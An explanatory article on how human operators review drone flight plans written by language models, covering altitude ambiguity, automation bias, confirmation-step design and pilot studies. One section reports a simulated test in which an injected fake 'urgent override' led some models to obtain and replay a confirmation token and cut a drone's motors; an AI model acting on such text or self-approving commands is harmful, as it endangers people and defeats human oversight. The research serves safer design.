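# Human Approval of Drone Flight Plans Written by Language Models

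## What the operator is asked to approve

Drones, or uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs), do much of their routine work on autopilot. For an inspection, a survey or a search, a person marks the route as points on a map, adds heights, speeds and camera instructions, and sends the plan to the aircraft, which then flies it. Planning a route this way takes training and time. In the past few years, researchers have given part of the job to large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that a person can ask for a flight in ordinary words. Chen, Que and colleagues (2025) screened 997 papers for *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* and kept 74 that combine the two technologies. Products have followed. In August 2026, the manufacturer DJI announced a feature that generates routes from plain-language descriptions, with a manual review before the flight (DJI Enterprise,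 *DJI FlightHub 2 Update*, 2026).

In several of these systems, a human operator decides whether the drone flies a flight plan. The planner, which consists of the language model and the tools it calls, turns the request into this plan, a machine-readable list of waypoints, altitudes, speeds, camera actions and return settings. The operator sees a preview, which may combine a map, a height profile, a table, text, code or a simulation. The system then waits for the operator to approve, edit or reject the plan. This confirmation step protects people and equipment only if the operator notices when a plan is wrong.

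### From request to takeoff

Suppose an operator types "circle the north mast at 40 m, photograph all sides, come back". The mast is 30 m tall and stands on a rise 25 m higher than the drone's takeoff point. The operator wants the drone to fly 40 m above the ground at the mast, which is 10 m above the mast's top.

The planner first breaks the sentence into parts that other software can use: an action, a target, a height, a camera task and an ending. In an example from Chen and colleagues, "Please fly over the building complex and take photos" becomes a short record with a fly command, a set of coordinates and a photo action. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a typed sentence into a flyable trajectory for a large fixed-wing cargo drone. Its language model extracts a reference point, a kind of target and a radius of 5,000 m from "I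 would like to check all forests near Purdue University within 5 km." That sentence does not include the number of drones, so the pilot has to supply it in a later message.

An autopilot needs coordinates, so a name such as "north mast" has to be converted into them. Yuan and colleagues' system searches a map service, in one case the public map OpenStreetMap. In *ARIES-Mission2* (2026), one language model extracts the targets from the instruction, and a second model, trained on images as well as text, marks their pixel positions on a satellite picture. Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026), in *UAV-SwarmAgent*, also have a model mark targets on an aerial map. They reject any answer that places several separate objects in a straight, evenly spaced row, because they regard this pattern as a sign that the model made the points up.

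Ordinary software often then computes the route. Yuan and colleagues use the language model only to read the request and leave the route to optimisation algorithms that account for restricted airspace, weather and the population below. Han, Quan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch*, recommend much the same division, with the language model as the interface and specialised modules responsible for making sure the flight is physically possible. In an early prototype by Sautenkov and colleagues, the language model wrote the routing code itself, and one model silently rescaled the coordinates, which shifted every route. They moved that work into fixed tools. Fixed tools don't correct errors made earlier in the process, though, so a route optimiser given the wrong mast will still compute an accurate circle around it.

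The operator then sees a preview of the plan. Sautenkov and colleagues' system draws the waypoints over the map before it dispatches the drones. In Yuan and colleagues' interface, the pilot accepts a plan in text, then a route, then a detailed path, and only then clicks to upload. After approval, the plan goes to the autopilot, the control software aboard the aircraft. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes "managed missions", in which a server uploads the waypoints, the autopilot flies them, and the language model monitors the flight but does not revise the plan. In a design like this, the drone carries out any mistake the operator misses unless a person or one of a few fixed safety rules interrupts the flight.

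### The parts of a flight plan

A waypoint is a position in latitude and longitude with an altitude. A flight plan contains much more than waypoints, as DJI's published file format shows. According to DJI's *Overview* of the format, a plan is a package with two main files. The template file holds the settings a person would want to edit, such as the area to survey and how far the photographs should overlap. Software uses the template to calculate an execution file, which contains the exact movements and camera instructions the drone follows. A preview drawn from the template therefore shows the operator the settings behind the flight, but not the numbers the drone will use.

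DJI's *Common Elements* lists the settings that the two files share. The heading mode points the drone's nose along the route, at a set angle, or towards a point of interest, which is the natural choice for circling a mast. Facing a point of interest only turns the aircraft horizontally, so the camera's vertical tilt must be set separately. The turn mode determines whether the drone stops at a waypoint or curves through it. Photographs can be triggered by arrival at a waypoint, a time interval or a distance flown, and each group of camera actions applies between a first and a last waypoint.

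The return settings control how the flight ends and how the drone responds to some problems before then. DroneDeploy's technical reference *Wayline Flights* lists a return-to-home height and a choice of hovering, landing or returning if the drone loses the signal from its remote controller. A related setting, which DJI's support staff explain in the forum thread *out of control action and exit wayline when rc lost*, determines whether a drone that has lost the signal continues its route or starts the lost-signal action. An operator can easily skip these fields because they have no effect when the flight goes well. On the mast flight, a return height carelessly set to 40 m could cause a crash, because the mast's top is 55 m above the takeoff point and a drone heading straight home from the far side of the circle would fly into it.

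Altitude is the hardest part of the plan to read, because the number means little until the operator knows where the measurement starts. The documentation of ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, distinguishes altitude above sea level, altitude above the ground directly below the drone, and altitude relative to the home position, which is normally the takeoff point. The ground station, the program on the operator's screen, displays the relative one. To get from one to another takes a subtraction, which SPH Engineering's *Altitude*, a page from the manual for its planning software, gives as:

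height above ground = drone's altitude above sea level − terrain's elevation above sea level

If the takeoff point lies 200 m above sea level, the ground at the mast is at 225 m and the mast's top at 255 m. The "40 m" in the request could then mean any of these:

| 40 m measured from | Above sea level | Above the takeoff point | Above the ground at the mast | Compared with the mast's top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
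| the takeoff point | 240 m | 40 m | 15 m | 15 m below |
| the ground at the mast | 265 m | 65 m | 40 m | 10 m above |
| sea level | 40 m | 160 m below | 185 m below | 215 m below |

People seldom specify which they mean. An earlier *DJI FlightHub 2 Update* (April 2026) from DJI Enterprise includes the sample command "Circle the annotated search zone at 50 meters", without specifying where the 50 meters is measured from. Ramos Silva and Burke ask for "20 metres above the ground" in one test mission and just "20 metres" in another. The omission makes no difference over flat ground.

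The same ambiguity causes errors in software. Ramos Silva and Burke report that mixed altitude references turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground five times in their own code. In one case the reference had moved, because the autopilot resets its zero altitude to wherever the operator last armed the motors. The documentation for mwp, a mission planner for another open-source autopilot, also warns operators that if the drone starts from lower ground than the plan assumed, every relative altitude drops by the same amount, which could put the flight path into the terrain.

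Asking for height above ground does not remove the problem either, because somebody still has to know the shape of the ground. DJI Enterprise cautions that the above-ground heights in its software come from a global elevation model that may be inaccurate. A reply in the forum thread *Follow surface mode* explains that DJI's terrain-following setting exists only in the template. The template is converted into an execution file, which contains heights measured from the start point or from WGS84, a standard mathematical model of the Earth's surface.

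### Three faulty plans for one mast

Three versions of the mast plan, each with a single fault, will serve as test cases.

In fault A, the plan measures the 40 m altitude from the takeoff point, so the drone circles 15 m above the ground, halfway up the mast, instead of 10 m above the top. If the mast has guy wires, the circle may cross them. Nothing in the plan itself looks odd, because 40 m is an ordinary height, the overhead map looks correct, and the altitude field matches the request.

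In fault B, the planner matches "north mast" to a mast with a similar name on the next site. The height, circle and photographs are all correct for that mast. The preview shows a neat circle around a mast, and the operator can tell it is the wrong mast only from the surroundings, the coordinates or the distance from the takeoff point.

In fault C, the drone goes to the right mast at the right height but doesn't photograph one side of it. A single wrong number can cause this. For example, suppose the drone is meant to circle the mast from waypoint 0 to waypoint 8, taking a picture every few metres. If the group of camera actions ends at waypoint 6, the drone flies the last quarter of the circle without taking pictures, though the map still shows a full circle. Fault C is unlikely to hurt anyone, but it wastes the flight, and if nobody notices, a cracked bracket on the unphotographed side would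 go unreported.

### Automation bias, its two errors, and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output, or to be reassured by the lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first studied it mainly in aviation, and later in medicine and other fields. They divide the resulting mistakes into two types.

A commission error is following an automated recommendation that is wrong. For example, an operator who has walked the site may know that the mast stands on a rise, which is evidence against the plan in fault A. The operator makes a commission error if they see "40 m" and a tidy circle and approve the plan without using that evidence.

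An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the automation did not point it out. For example, a preview might list automatic warnings about airspace, battery and height. Fault C would leave this list empty because none of the checks concerns photographs. The operator could then take the empty list as a sign that the plan is sound and never check whether the camera covers all four sides.

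Commission and omission errors overlap more in plan review than in a cockpit. Every plan is a recommendation, so approving a bad one is always a commission error in the literal sense. It can also be an omission error if the operator was relying on a warning that never came. The distinction still matters, because an extra automatic check might have caught the empty-list mistake but would have been less help to the operator who ignored what they already knew about the hill.

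Complacency is a lapse of attention in which the operator checks the automation's output too little, usually because it has been reliable so far. One common definition is that people detect fewer faults with automation than when they do the same task by hand. For example, an operator might stop opening the height profile after sixty good inspection plans, and the sixty-first plan has fault A. The operator misses it because they never looked at the evidence, not because they misjudged it. Some researchers regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping forms of one problem, and a log that records only "approved" doesn't show which one occurred.

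### Before the flight and during it

Approving a plan is a different task from monitoring a flight, though the same person may do both. The plan doesn't change during review and the drone stays on the ground, so the operator can zoom in, measure, look something up or ask a colleague. During a flight, the operator watches position, battery and video as they change, with perhaps a few seconds to act. Yuan and colleagues separate the roles, with a pilot who accepts the plan stage by stage and a safety pilot who then watches the aircraft and can take over.

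Monitoring can catch problems that no preview could show, such as a gust, a failing battery or a crane that arrived that morning. It is less useful for catching the mast faults. With fault A, a ground station that displays relative altitude will show 40 m throughout, as the operator approved, and only someone looking at the drone or its video would see how low it is. With fault B, every reading is normal. Fault C may go unnoticed until someone sorts the photographs after landing, and may be missed even then.

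### Judging a finished answer

Sautenkov and colleagues describe the operator's new job as a move "from plotting to checking". In their system, the model turns one sentence into routes for up to five drones, leaving the operator to verify them. They tested it only in simulation, without human participants, and say the first question for a user study is whether operators catch the errors. Of 255 simulated missions, 11 failed, five of them because the model put no waypoint near the fire or other incident the drones were supposed to find. A house without a waypoint looks like any other on the map, so an operator could catch this error before dispatch only by having already thought about which houses the drones should visit.

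Someone who plots a route by hand has to find the mast to draw a circle around it, and has to consider the ground it stands on to choose a height. They can still make mistakes. An operator at a confirmation step is given a finished plan and can approve it without locating the mast or looking at a contour line. Looking over the plan for errors is then a much weaker test than comparing it with a plan the operator worked out independently, as fault A shows. The request was for 40 m, and the faulty plan has 40 m in its altitude field. A correct plan has 65 m, measured from the takeoff point, so an operator who hasn't done the calculation has more reason to question the correct plan than the faulty one.

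## Where to put the confirmation step

A drone system can ask for confirmation after the planner has picked a target, after software has computed the route, just before the upload, or during the flight. Two companies and four research groups have made different choices about when to ask, and the timing affects which mistakes an operator can see.

### The designs in use

DJI's assistant, Copilot, is part of FlightHub 2, the company's online platform for running drones remotely. In the first release, announced in April 2026, Copilot read the drone's status and the waypoints marked in a project, split the request into steps and carried them out. DJI Enterprise didn't mention a review in the announcement. In August, DJI added route generation. Copilot generates a route from marked waypoints, a drawn area, a single point or a sentence, and the operator must review eight items by hand before the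 drone flies it. DJI Enterprise names seven of them: takeoff and landing locations, airspace restrictions, altitude and obstacles, mission parameters, range and battery, weather, and monitoring of the flight.

Monitoring happens after takeoff, so nobody can complete the monitoring item at the confirmation step. The destination isn't among the seven items, so an operator whose plan leads to the wrong mast, as in fault B, would have to notice the error while checking something else.

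DJI promotes route generation for people without training in route planning, and for emergencies that leave a pilot no time to plan. Reviewing a generated route still takes knowledge and time, which these users may not have. For example, they may not ask where "40 m" is measured from, because they don't know to ask or because they are hurrying to send a drone to a fire.

*AI Drone Operations with DJI FlightHub 2 Copilot*, an account by the dealer GNSS.ae, describes what happens after a typed or spoken command. Copilot searches the project's saved points for the place, then an outside map. It marks the place on the map, and the operator confirms the marker or moves it. Copilot then works out the altitude and route, runs an optimiser if the operator has switched it on, and presents a summary of the destination, altitude and intended actions. The drone moves only after a second approval. The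 account does not mention the eight items, which may apply only to generated routes.

FlytBase, which makes software for running drone fleets, sells a similar assistant under the same name. According to its product page, the assistant asks for missing details, shows the plan and "executes only after you confirm". In its documentation, however, FlytBase describes voice commands that the drone carries out in real time, and does not mention a confirmation. A buyer would have to try the product to learn which description is right.

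*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM-CRF, which gives the operator the fullest preview among the research systems. LLM-CRF plans searches for a group of drones, and Ji and colleagues tested it in a simulator. The operator sees a short summary and the program that the drones will run, and can open the model's reasoning on request. If the operator rejects the plan, the reason becomes a constraint and the planner tries again. If the operator approves, the program goes directly to the simulator or the drones. Ji and colleagues argue that this completely removes the risk of the model introducing errors during execution. It does prevent the model from changing the program after approval, but the drones will still carry out any error that was already in the program.

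UAV-SwarmAgent, the system by Sautenkov and colleagues, draws the waypoints over a map and then calls a single tool that divides them among the drones, computes the routes and sends the drones out. The operator therefore sees the waypoints before any routes exist. Sautenkov and colleagues believe an operator can use the map to catch an error, but they don't say that the system waits for the operator to respond.

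*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) places the confirmation step during the flight and requires it only for some decisions. In its system, CAIRN, drones search for a missing person. CAIRN gives each of five search strategies a probability of success and updates it as the drones find clues. In one example, searching the region around the person's last known position has a probability of 65%, and the next best strategy has 12%. A drone may act alone within the regional search but needs human approval to switch to another strategy. In a second example, four strategies have probabilities between 21% and 23%, and the fifth has 12%. A drone may switch among the first four if it notifies the operator, and it needs permission only to switch to the fifth.

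CAIRN also consults a person when software agents that check for safety, legal and ethical problems produce conflicting assessments. The operator can approve, refuse or modify the proposed tasks. A minor action, such as a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree, needs no approval. Fixed limits on altitude, range, battery and permitted areas apply to actions the drones take without approval.

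DroneServer, by Ramos Silva and Burke, sits between a language model and the autopilot. It offers the model 98 commands and requires confirmation for some of them, including cutting the motors, switching the power, disarming in the air and erasing all the flight logs. When the model sends one of these, the server replies with a plain-language statement of the consequence and a token, a code that works once, only for that command, and expires after a short time. The command runs only if the model's software sends it again with the token. Ramos Silva and Burke don't list ordinary takeoffs or mission starts among the commands that need confirmation, so the three faulty mast plans could probably fly without any.

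DroneServer compares a whole mission with a geofence, a boundary that the drone may not cross, before uploading it. A fence drawn tightly around the right site would stop fault B even if nobody noticed the wrong mast. DroneServer checks the token before it checks altitude, speed and the fence. If a person has to answer, it makes more sense to run the automatic checks first, so that the operator doesn't spend time on a plan that the software will refuse.

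### The whole plan, each step, or only exceptions

Approving the whole plan at once lets the operator compare its parts. Fault C, for instance, is a mismatch between the waypoints and the camera actions, each of which could pass on its own. The operator is also interrupted only once per flight. The disadvantage is that the operator has to think about the target, altitude, camera and return settings at the same time, and the plan already looks finished even if it circles the wrong mast.

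Approving in steps separates these questions. In the sequence that GNSS.ae describes, the operator sees a marker on the map before there is any route, and has only one thing to decide. This is probably the best chance to catch fault B. In Yuan and colleagues' work on cargo drones, the pilot accepts a text, then a route, then a detailed path. But each step adds a request, and operators may pay less attention if requests come too often. Later processing can also change what the operator has already approved, so the operator still needs to check the complete plan at the end.

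Waiting for approval uses more battery once the drone is flying. GNSS.ae reports that Copilot takes one destination per command and asks for approval before flying there. An inspection with four stops would then need four approvals, and the drone would probably be hovering during three of them.

Asking only about exceptions demands the least attention from the operator, but it works only if the system detects the exceptions. All three mast plans look routine. A planner may match "north mast" to the wrong mast with high confidence, and a rule that refers only uncertain cases to a person would then let the plan through. In CAIRN, a language model rates how relevant a clue is and also helps draft the list of questions for the operator. In an example from Cleland-Huang and colleagues, a cyclist went missing on a red bike, and the model was asked twice about a damaged blue bike. It rated the bike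 relevant once and irrelevant once. Whether the operator gets a question could therefore depend on which rating the model gives.

The three mast faults would reach the operator as follows:

| Fault | Approval of the whole plan | Approval of each step | Approval of exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: circle too low | Visible if the preview shows the mast and the ground beside the route | Visible at the altitude step, under the same condition | No question, because 40 m is an ordinary height |
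| B: wrong mast | Visible on the map, among many other details | Visible at the target step, before a route exists | No question, unless the mast lies outside a fence |
| C: one side not photographed | Visible if the preview marks where the camera works | Easy to miss if the route and the camera have separate steps | No question, unless software checks photo coverage |

For a planned inspection, it is probably best to have a person confirm the target first, then approve the whole plan once all the computation is finished. During a flight, one person may be supervising several drones and can't answer every question, so confirmation is better kept for exceptions. In Cleland-Huang and colleagues' simulated search for a lost girl, one of seven drones found a red hat by a lake. The evidence was not strong enough for the system to change strategy alone, so a person confirmed the switch.

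Some products also let an operator approve many flights at once. FlytBase turns a typed request into a stored workflow that can run on a schedule or after a trigger. According to DJI Enterprise, the August release of FlightHub 2 lets an alert launch a drone with a delay of 0 seconds. That leaves no time for review, so a person has to review the plan when setting up the workflow. Advance approval can work for a fixed patrol over familiar ground, provided that software checks the weather and airspace before each launch and a person periodically reviews the route again. If the planner writes the route after the alert, advance approval can't work because no person will have seen the route.

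### Editing, ticking and waiting

When a plan is nearly right, an operator who can only approve or reject it must either accept the flaw or start again. Editing the plan directly is quicker. In fault A, an operator who has worked out that the circle belongs 65 m above the takeoff point can change the number and leave the rest of the plan as it was.

An edit can also cause a new fault. Suppose the route and the camera actions both run from waypoint 0 to waypoint 6, and the operator adds two waypoints to complete the circle. Unless the software extends the camera actions to waypoint 8, the edit creates fault C. The edited plan therefore needs a new preview and the same automatic checks as the original.

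When an operator rejects a plan and gives a reason, as in LLM-CRF, the planner makes the correction. This helps an operator who can see what is wrong but not how to fix it. Ji and colleagues report that, in simulator trials, the system replanned successfully in 97% of the cases that operators flagged. But a language model that rewrites a plan can also change parts the operator did not object to. An operator who asked for a higher circle will naturally check the height, and might miss that the circle has moved to another mast. The second preview should list every difference from the first, including those the operator did not request.

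The operator could tick each of DJI's eight items or approve them all with a single button. Separate ticks give each subject a place in the review, leave a more useful record than "approved", and let the system ask again about part of a plan. The weather, airspace and battery can change within a few hours, while the height of the mast won't, so a system could let some ticks expire after an hour and keep the others for as long as the plan stays the same. But an operator can click eight boxes as thoughtlessly as one, and will get faster at it with practice. Ticks are worth having where each one refers to something specific the operator can look up in the preview, rather than something as broad as "mission parameters".

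If the operator doesn't answer before takeoff, the drone should stay on the ground. DroneServer applies this rule to its critical commands, which can't be run with an expired token. A system that launches after a countdown unless somebody objects would take off even if the operator was away and hadn't approved the plan.

During a flight there is no equally simple default, since hovering uses the battery. When data from the drone stops arriving, Ramos Silva and Burke's server still accepts commands to hold position, return or land, but refuses commands to take off or fly somewhere new. The same rule would suit an unanswered question. In their system, emergency commands to land or return never wait for a token. GNSS.ae says the emergency stop in Copilot bypasses the chat and goes directly to the aircraft.

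A second request can arrive while the first is still on the screen. DJI's *指令飞行* ("command flight"), a page of its developer documentation, describes a pop-up that asks a drone's user to let remote software take control. When another user sends a newer request, the older pop-up closes and reports that it was cancelled, which prevents a late click from approving the wrong request. However, the design uses the same code for a refusal and a technical error, so someone reading the log later can't tell them apart or count how often operators reject plans.

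### A person has to answer

Under any of these arrangements, the answer must come from a person, not the planner. DroneServer shows how a confirmation step can fail to ensure this. In simulated flights, Ramos Silva and Burke gave language models a message posing as an urgent override. It contained a made-up authorisation code and told the model to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 m and erase the flight logs. The server rejected the code and the climb, but some models then requested the motor cut, received a genuine token in the server's reply, sent it back, and cut the simulated drone's motors. These included a large model with 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a small one with 4 billion.

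The token stops a model that issues a dangerous command by accident or invents a code. But the server sends the token to the same software that made the request, so a model can complete the exchange without any human knowing. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the confirmation needs a second step outside that channel, which they leave to future work. Only the fixed limits on altitude, speed and area held in every trial, and they would not catch a plan like fault A, which breaks none of them.

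A system should send the approval request to something the planner cannot operate, such as the remote controller or a screen with its own login. DJI's pop-up is an example, although it grants control of the drone rather than approving a particular plan. An ordinary button on the operator's computer may not be enough if the planner can also use that computer.

Typing "yes" into the chat is an even weaker form of confirmation, because the planner interprets the reply. The planner might take "Yes, but a bit higher" as approval of the old plan, or of a new plan that the operator has not seen. The chat is a good place to discuss a plan, but separate software should collect the decision.

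The confirmation also has to cover every way of reaching the same result. Ramos Silva and Burke found that DroneServer required a token for its motor-cut command, but one mode of its emergency stop cut the motors without one. They have since fixed this. In a plan-review system, the equivalent flaw would be a second upload command that skips the confirmation step.

CAIRN is designed to let software approve some actions. When a task is too demanding for a drone to take on alone, it goes into a queue, and either a person or the program that coordinates the swarm can release it. This may be a sensible way to handle detours, but the program's approval shouldn't count as human review. The log should record whether a person or the program approved each task.

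### What flies must be what the operator saw

An operator's approval is worth little if the plan changes afterwards. Sautenkov and colleagues don't say whether the silent rescaling of coordinates in the UAV-SwarmAgent prototype happened before or after the waypoints appeared on the map. If it happened after, the operator would see correct points while every drone flew to shifted ones, and even careful checking of the preview would not reveal the error. A scale error of 4% would move a point 1 km from the map's origin by 40 m, which could put the drone over the neighbour's house.

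Their fixed dispatch tool removes this opportunity for error, but the operator still approves the drones' destinations without seeing their routes. Copilot's sequence is better in this respect because the optimiser runs before the operator sees the route. The final confirmation should come after the last program that can change the plan.

The most direct way to guarantee a match is to freeze the plan file. In DJI's format, that means the execution file. Freezing only the template would leave room for a different result if somebody ran the calculation again with a newer version of the software or a different terrain map. The procedure could go like this:

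1. The software finishes every calculation and writes the execution file.
2. It locks the file and computes a fingerprint, a short code derived from the entire contents. Changing one digit of one altitude produces a different code.
3. It builds the preview from the locked file. A description that the planner writes from memory could leave out an error or describe the plan that the planner meant to make.
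4. The operator approves, and the system stores the fingerprint with the operator's name, the time and the drone that will fly.
5. Just before the upload, the software computes the fingerprint again. If the two codes differ, it refuses to upload the file and returns the new version to the operator.
6. After the upload, the software reads the plan back from the autopilot and compares the waypoints, altitudes and actions with the approved ones, in case something went wrong on the way.

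This procedure requires new approval after any change. Neither the planner nor an engineer can skip it because a correction seems small. This will sometimes be annoying, since an operator who moves one waypoint by a metre has to approve the plan again, but displaying only the difference can make that quick. Letting small changes through would be more convenient, but somebody would have to define "small", and a rescaled map, which consists of many small changes, could get through without approval.

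Freezing the plan works less well when the plan is a program, as in LLM-CRF, because a program can react to events. In Ji and colleagues' test mission, one drone maps the obstacles while a second searches for survivors at low altitude, so the second drone's path can depend on what the first one finds. Locking the program fixes its instructions but not that path. The operator therefore needs to approve limits on the drones' choices, such as the search area, the lowest altitude and the latest return time, and software outside the program has to enforce them.

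Even an ordinary list of waypoints doesn't fully determine what the drone will do. In a DroneServer managed mission, the server sends the drone home when the battery falls to 25% and makes it land at 10%. Safety rules like these should be able to interrupt a frozen plan, and the operator should see them in the preview because they may change the flight.

The drone's flight path also depends on facts outside the plan file. Suppose the operator approves a correct version of the mast plan, with the circle 65 m above the takeoff point and 10 m above the top of the mast. Because the gate is locked, the crew then parks and takes off from a spot 12 m lower. If the file gives heights relative to the takeoff point, the drone will circle 2 m below the top of the mast, even though the file is unchanged and its fingerprint still matches. The approval therefore has to include the takeoff position, and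 the system should ask for approval again if the drone is about to take off from somewhere else.

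## How pilots check plans made by a computer

Freezing the plan file guarantees that the drone flies what the operator approved, including any fault the operator missed. In the early 1990s, researchers ran the experiment that comes closest to measuring how often people miss faults in a finished plan. They gave airline pilots a route-planning program, set it up to propose a bad route in one of four problems, and recorded what the pilots did.

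### Three versions of one program

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested 30 airline pilots who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot trained on the flight-planning program for about an hour and a half and then worked on four problems. In each problem, an airliner in flight had bad weather ahead, and the pilot had to decide what to do. One screen showed the routes on a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. A second listed fuel, arrival time and expected turbulence for up to four routes.

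All the pilots could look at the same data, but the program came in three versions, with ten pilots using each. In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking from one navigation point to the next, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and times. The on-request version added a search tool that let the pilot set the worst turbulence and rain they would accept and returned the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also proposed a route as soon as a problem appeared on the screen. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer NASA report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reproduces the wording that pilots using the automatic version heard. They were told that the computer had looked for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation, and that they could accept it, keep the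 original plan or develop their own.

The on-request version is most like a drone system with a language-model planner, because the pilot states some conditions and gets back a finished route.

The third problem contained the bad proposal. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio was two minutes past takeoff, with thunderstorms scattered along its path. Some reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. If the pilot allowed no turbulence or rain, the computer proposed an eastern route between two severe storms, which could easily have grown together. If the pilot allowed a little of each, it proposed a better route to the west. The stricter conditions produced the more dangerous route because the computer treated the forecast as certain and left no margin for error.

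The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten, who did each of the following:

| | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Problem 1: worked out more than one route in detail | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Problem 2: chose the faster northern route | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Problem 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Problem 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

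According to the NASA report's abstract, one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. The actual counts were four pilots and one. Neither publication gives a significance test for this difference. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, a gap at least this wide would occur about 30% of the time even if the two versions had the same effect. The result is a warning worth taking seriously, but "four times" is a poor estimate of how much an automatic suggestion raises the risk.

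The statistical evidence from the first problem is firmer. On a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, all 30 pilots went north around a storm. Nearly everyone who had a computer-generated route took it, while six of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes stayed farther from the storm. Layton and colleagues put the probability of such a difference arising by chance below 0.4%. All of these routes were acceptable, so the suggestion did no harm here, but it changed how much the pilots explored and how much margin they left around the storm.

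The computer helped in the second problem. Four of the ten sketching pilots chose a southern route into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the ten never opened the wind map. In the third problem, another sketching pilot avoided the bad gap by flying all the way around the storms, and used 24% more fuel than on the western route. A drone company that made its operators draw every route by hand to keep them attentive could expect similar waste.

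### Why they accepted it

The pilots thought aloud as they worked so the researchers could follow how each one reached a decision. In the first problem, pilots who sketched the route had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or continue past the forecast storm. They zoomed in on the map to choose the next leg and saw that the shorter one passed close to the storm. Several then asked what would happen if the storm moved farther than predicted.

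With the other two versions, 18 of 20 pilots viewed the computer's complete route on a map of the whole country, and at that scale it looked fine. One of them set his conditions, saw that the proposed route was shorter and left plenty of fuel, and selected it. He said nothing aloud to suggest he had considered that the forecast might be wrong. Half the pilots with the automatic version never displayed the network of airways the route was built from, so they could not have compared the route's individual legs with the alternatives.

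In the third problem, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, far more than in the other groups. Several looked at the suggested eastern route, generated a western one, and rejected it because of moderate turbulence on its last third. They then accepted the eastern route without checking its weather as carefully. In particular, they didn't ask whether the storms on either side of it might grow.

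One of these pilots compared the suggested route's fuel and time with those of the original plan before looking at any weather. After the experiment, he said he would prefer the western route. A pilot using the sketching version, who had drawn the poor eastern route himself one leg at a time, also said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Both men knew enough to reject the route they had chosen. A drone operator could therefore approve a bad plan for a reason they would disown a few minutes later, even if the system's log records that they opened the map, checked the height profile and considered an alternative.

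Layton and colleagues found "overreliance" a shallow explanation because it doesn't tell a designer what to change. In their account, sketching led pilots to a close-up view when they had to choose a leg, and that view prompted a question about the forecast, which a complete route on a national map did not. The researchers admit making the same mistake as the pilots. They had predicted in general terms that suggestions would discourage people from thinking about uncertainty, but they did not foresee that this would matter in the first problem.

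In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers, the airline staff on the ground who plan and follow flights. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They concluded that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation affects both how the person assesses the situation and how they compare the options. A poor suggestion can strongly influence the person to make a poor decision.

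This conclusion is a problem for a confirmation step, because a reviewer is useful for having a separate view of the situation. If the plan shapes that view, the reviewer can agree with a plan that is wrong. With fault B, an operator who first sees the site with a circle drawn around a mast may assume it is the north mast and interpret the nearby road and buildings to fit. If asked to point to the north mast on a map without the plan drawn on it, the same operator would have to recognise it from the road and buildings.

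### Missed failures and a false fire warning

The route experiment tested only one bad proposal. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested 25 airline pilots on several kinds of failure. They flew a simulator whose automation loaded instructions from air traffic control directly into the aircraft's systems, and sometimes loaded or carried out an instruction incorrectly. The errors involved an altitude, a heading and a radio frequency. The pilots could have found each of them on the ordinary displays, but they missed about 55%.

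The task in which pilots made these omission errors resembles plan review quite closely. A pilot had received an instruction, the computer had turned it into a setting, and the pilot had to compare the two. This comparison was easier than the one in fault A, because an altitude from air traffic control has an agreed reference.

The same simulator displayed a false message that an engine was on fire, while the engine's other instruments gave normal readings. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, but in interviews the pilots said that such a message would not be enough for them to do so, and that they would reduce the engine to idle instead. About two thirds of them also remembered at least one other sign of fire that the simulator had never shown.

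Because of these false memories, an operator may sincerely tell someone investigating a bad approval that they checked the height profile and it was clear, when they never opened it or it showed a collision. Asking operators whether they checked is therefore a weak way to measure checking. A record of which parts of the preview they opened is better, although it can't show what they took in.

Shutting down an engine on a false alarm also differs from approving a plan, because a real fire may leave little time and many pilots would rather lose an engine than wait for a second sign. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a laboratory experiment that removed much of that difficulty. In it, 80 students watched gauges and did other tasks in a simple flight simulation. Half had an aid that signalled when a gauge needed a response. The researchers told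 everyone that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but could fail.

Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation 65% of the time. The correct information was on the screen throughout, and the students knew it was more trustworthy than the aid.

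Neither error rate is a reliable forecast for drone operators, because the students had no flight training, had no stake in the outcome, and were doing several things at once. The comparison between the two groups is more useful. It shows that having an aid that was nearly always right made people worse at a simple check when the aid failed than people who had never had it.

### Where attention goes

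People seem to miss more of an automatic system's failures when they have other tasks to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked people to steer a cursor and manage fuel while an automatic system checked for engine faults. People caught about a third of the faults the system missed when it failed at a constant rate, and about 82% when its reliability rose and fell during the session. When monitoring the system was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

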